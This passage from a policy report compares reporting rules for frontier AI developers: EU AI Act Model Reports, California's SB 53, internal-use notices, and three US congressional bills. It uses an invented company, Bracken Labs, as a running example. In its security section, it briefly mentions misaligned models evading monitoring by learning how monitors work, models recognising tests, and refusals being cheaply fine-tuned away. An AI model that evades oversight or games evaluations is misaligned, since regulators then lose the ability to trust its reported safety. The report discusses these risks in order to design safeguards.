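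Regular reports are easier to plan and harder to avoid by arguing about when use began. They can also cover changes that involve no new model, such as giving an old one access to more systems. But they can miss a model's whole period of internal use. Suppose Bracken Labs uses a model internally for six weeks before releasing it, and reports on whatever is in use on the last day of each quarter. If the start date is random, the chance that a reporting date falls within those 42 days is:

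42 / 91 ≈ 46%

More than half of such models would be released before they appeared in an internal-use report. With six months between reports, the chance falls to about 23%. A quarterly report that covered every model used since the previous one would leave no gaps in the record, but it could still come out after a model's release.

A reporting requirement triggered by internal use gives the state information while it can still influence the outcome. The burden depends on how often the requirement applies. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so fully assessing each one that an employee tried would be impractical. A cumulative test like the one that would suit modified public models could help, and a separate trigger could apply when a developer gives a model much wider access.

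The best arrangement would combine a short notice when internal use begins with a detailed periodic report. When a model began privileged work, the developer would send the state a one-page notice naming the model, its tasks, its access and its safeguards. The developer would cover all internal models in its quarterly summary and publish a redacted version on its website. If the company later released a model, its ordinary transparency report would include one more line giving the date internal use began. That line would take almost no effort to add, and it would let outsiders measure how long the company had used the model before releasing it.

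### Secrecy, security and the meaning of "use"

Companies have a good reason to object to immediate publication. A notice that a new model is in use internally would reveal to competitors that a training run had succeeded, perhaps months before the launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that news of a company devoting much more computing to internal work could push its rivals to do the same. Its main solution is for developers to tell regulators first and publish later. They would also give broad figures instead of exact amounts of computing.

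Delaying publication answers the commercial objection reasonably well, because a report on a months-old model is of little use to a competitor. It serves the public less well, because people may need a warning while the model is in use. The state could decide when a danger was urgent enough to justify publishing early, though SB 53 does not expressly let the Office of Emergency Services order that. AB 1 would let the office require a developer to disclose information about a critical safety incident.

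Security is a harder problem because a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help an outside attacker or, as the paper points out, a misaligned model trying to evade the monitoring. If the company published the details, a future model might learn them from its training data. The company can instead publish evidence of how well the monitoring works without revealing the mechanism. For example, Bracken Labs could disclose that testers tried 200 times to get a forbidden action past its monitors and succeeded six times, without describing how the monitors work or which attempts succeeded.

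Sending the details to the state creates a security risk, because a collection of summaries from every leading developer would attract hackers. The office can reduce that risk by leaving the most sensitive material at the companies and having cleared staff or embedded evaluators read it there. Making the summaries too vague to be worth stealing would be a mistake.

Some companies may fear embarrassment. The paper concedes that summaries cannot remove this fear, and argues that finding a worrying use early is in the developer's own interest. That argument may persuade a careful company, but a legal duty is meant for companies that would rather not know about such uses.

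Any rule that requires an assessment before internal use needs to define "use". If running the model at all counted, a developer would have to complete the assessment before running the tests it requires. The definition therefore needs an exception for evaluation, like the one SB 53 has for outside access, but developers may be tempted under either exception to call ordinary work a test. The number of users is a poor measure of how much the use matters, since one automated agent that controls a training system may matter more than 1,000 employees asking questions.

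The paper's idea of privileged tasks works better because it depends on what the model can affect. Under it, Bracken Labs could test a new model in isolation without giving notice. It would have to give notice when the model first changed production code, generated training data for another model or evaluated another model's safety. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a model that only suggests code for a human to copy. But a company can record when it gives a model permission to act on its systems, and an evaluator can check those records later.

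## Reports that go to a regulator: the European Union and proposals in Congress

In the European Union, a developer sends a detailed safety report, called the Model Report, to the European Commission's AI Office when it puts a model on sale. The office supervises general-purpose AI models. The public may get only a summary of the report. Three proposals in the US Congress would also involve the government before or during a release and would let officials block a dangerous model.

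### The binding Act and the voluntary Code

The EU's AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever it is based. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as having systemic risk.

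A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be classified as having systemic risk in Europe but would not require a transparency report in California. Many of the Claude models in Anthropic's December statement may be in this position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, while SB 53 leaves open whether it counts.

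Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for developers of these models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The article does not mention a Model Report. That document comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. A company that does not sign the Code must still fulfil the four duties and show in some other way that it has done so.

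CSET also says signatories have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. However, the Code's stated objectives include a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to this report. The news site PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign.

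The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, getting access to a model and ordering a recall, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a signatory that sends a Model Report late or with too little detail breaks its commitment under the Code but does not automatically violate the Act. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

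### What the Model Report contains

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likens the Model Report to a model card, but the AI Office should get considerably more than most cards contain. Under the Code, a developer must provide:

- a description of the model, how it was trained, and how people use it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models;
- a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, with the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail;
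- the results of all relevant evaluations, including how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how they graded it and how it compared with humans;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
- the safety and security measures, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The Code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not list harmful manipulation.

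These contents would supply most of the facts a reader needs to check a claim such as "no significant uplift". The random samples are especially useful because officials can see what the model wrote and judge whether the developer graded it fairly. But five samples will usually miss a rare problem. If 2% of a model's answers show that it recognised the test, the chance that five samples include at least one such answer is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. With 100 samples, the chance would be 87%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the value of this rule depends on how often it does.

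### Deadlines and updates

The AI Office learns about a large model well before it gets the Model Report. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, which can happen before training begins. SB 53 does not require an equivalent notice.

The Model Report is due by the time the developer places the model on the European market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the developer submits the report before the model goes on the market, but the Code sets no minimum gap between the two. The Code also allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must immediately send an interim report that justifies the release and describes any technical advances that change the wider risks. Customers could therefore use the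 model for three weeks before the regulator sees the detailed test results.

After release, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined", the phrase that OpenAI later adopted in its own framework. The grounds include:

- a material change in what the model can do, for example because of more training, new tools or more computing per answer;
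- a material change in how people use it;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate.

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the update before offering the changed model to customers. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will be on the market within a month. These rules cover several changes that SB 53 probably misses, such as giving an old model a web browser. They also apply when a model stays the same but the evidence about it gets worse.

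### Similar models and modified models

A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no change in its design or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of a flagship model could qualify, in which case the developer would not need outside evaluators or a public summary for it.

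The comparison covers safeguards as well as capability, so a weaker model with its filters removed should not qualify. This improves on a test like Anthropic's current one, which compares only capabilities. But lightweight benchmarks can miss a dangerous skill, and developers make the comparison themselves.

EU rules mostly avoid the question of what counts as a new model when the original developer makes the changes. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later development by the same company is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it takes. The developer therefore updates the original report and doesn't have to decide whether the change is "substantial" enough for a new one.

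According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 6.7 × 10^25. The firm in the earlier example, which fine-tuned such a model with 10^23 operations, would fall far short. A company that passes this limit with a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

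A fixed fraction is easy to apply but, like other compute thresholds, it can miss important changes that take little compute. A company could remove an open-weight model's refusals with a tiny amount of fine-tuning without having to submit a Model Report. The guidelines treat the figure as indicative. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

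### Outside evaluators and the public summary

The Code requires a developer to use independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, unless the model is similarly safe or safer on that risk, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The search could be, for instance, an open call lasting 20 business days. If it fails, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

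This rule is much stronger than SB 53's, but the second exception could weaken it, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the developer judges who is qualified. The Code limits this risk by requiring a developer that uses no evaluators to justify their absence in the Model Report.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken its safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for the summary and does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the developer will normally decide first. The only document that the Act itself makes public is a summary of the model's training content,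 which SB 53 does not require.

A European reader may therefore learn more about a model's catastrophic risks from a report that California requires than from anything the EU requires. A company that meets both sets of rules can still prepare much of the material only once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one framework can draw on both the Code and SB 53.

### One release under both systems

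Suppose Bracken Labs, the invented company from earlier sections, is a large frontier developer and has signed the Code. It begins training Bracken 1 on 1 June 2026 and releases it in California and Europe on 12 January 2027. In March the company gives the model a web browser, which materially increases its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

| Date | What the AI Office learns | What the public learns |
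|---|---|---|
| By 15 June 2026 | A model above 10^25 operations is in training | Nothing |
| 12 January 2027 | The full Model Report, or an interim one that justifies the release | The basic facts and four risk summaries in the transparency report |
| By 2 February | The full report, if Bracken Labs delayed it | Nothing more |
| March, when the browser launches | An updated report within five business days of its completion | Probably nothing, if "modified" covers only the model itself |
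| By early September | Another update, if the model has changed again and is still among the company's most capable | Nothing more |

On release day, Bracken Labs states in its public report that Bracken 1 "stayed below the thresholds" for weapons. The full Model Report would include the figures from the trial with novices, and officials could work out from them how inconclusive the trial was. Bracken Labs removed a sentence about unfixed software flaws from the public version, but officials would see it in the full report.

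The two systems also differ on outside evaluators, as the specimen report shows. Bracken Labs hired one company to attack its cyber filter and used no outsiders for the other risks, which satisfies SB 53. Under the Code, Bracken Labs would also have needed outside evaluators for weapons, loss of control and manipulation, or a good explanation for going without them.

The example assumes both launches happen on the same day. If Bracken Labs launched in Europe three months later, the Model Report would not be due until that launch. Before then, the AI Office would have to rely on the June notice and whatever the company had published in the United States.

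### The three proposals in Congress

The US government already reviews some models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). By October the process had become what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

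Three proposals would give federal oversight a legal basis, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
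| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Must meet government safety standards |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to California's approach. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the first version with Rep. Lori Trahan in July, and it went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office shows that the July version would have required every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report would have covered the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions, and risk assessments. California's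 SB 53 requires risk summaries only from large developers.

The July version would also have given the new regulator 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, which SB 53 leaves to each company. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would have had to hire a licensed private verifier and give it access to unredacted material at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could have suspended the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would have required a new finding.

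The July bill would have kept much of the verifiers' evidence confidential by exempting assessment reports given to the regulator from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The bill would also have blocked states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's summary named SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

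The MONITOR Act would change the purpose of a release report most. If a developer needs approval to release a model, its report becomes an application, and weak evidence can prevent the launch. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can publish worrying results and release the model the same day. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023.

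The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in giving the government its own evidence, because its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. They could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

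Its weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall about 15-fold in that time.

People who agree that somebody should check developers' reports also disagree about who should do it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers because they can adapt as methods change, without Congress writing technical standards into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to do the checking first, because an independent private market does not yet exist, and to hand work to approved private groups as that market develops. Starting with the government better fits the current shortage of evaluators, but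 licensed verifiers may be easier to sustain if the government cannot hire enough specialists.

### Confidential reports compared with public ones

A regulator can read the dangerous details and trade secrets that a public report has to leave out, and can notice when several companies rely on the same weak test.

These reports help only if the regulator reads them carefully. Suppose the AI Office receives four reports or updates a year from each of 15 developers, and each takes two specialists three weeks to review. That is 360 weeks of work a year, or about eight full-time staff, which is manageable as long as the law covers few companies. The website EU Artificial Intelligence Act reproduces a note in which the Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon stop serving its purpose. If 200 models each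 needed one such review a year, the office would need about 27 specialists and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

A regulator's willingness to act is harder to estimate than its staffing. An agency may avoid confronting a company that its government regards as a national asset, or it may approve a model and then be reluctant to admit a mistake. Political leaders can also change its priorities. When the reports and the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator reviews the reports carefully or does not read them, which is already a problem with the unpublished American framework.

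Outsiders can check public reports at no cost to the state. The Midas Project found the disputed sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing two public documents, which it could not have done with a Model Report that only the AI Office had. But outsiders can examine only what the developer chose to include, and they cannot stop a release or make the developer answer a question. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued in a September letter to the Senate that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards.

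A law could require both confidential and public reporting. Confidential reporting is better for dangerous details and for decisions that officials must make before a release. Public reporting is better for checking whether a company kept its promises, and only public reporting lets people outside the government see when a regulator fails to act.

The regulator would then need to publish information too. For each model, the AI Office could post the date it received the Model Report, whether it asked for more evidence, and whether the developer changed its safeguards or its launch as a result. The AI Act already requires the Commission to keep a public list of systemic-risk models, and these facts could be added to it.
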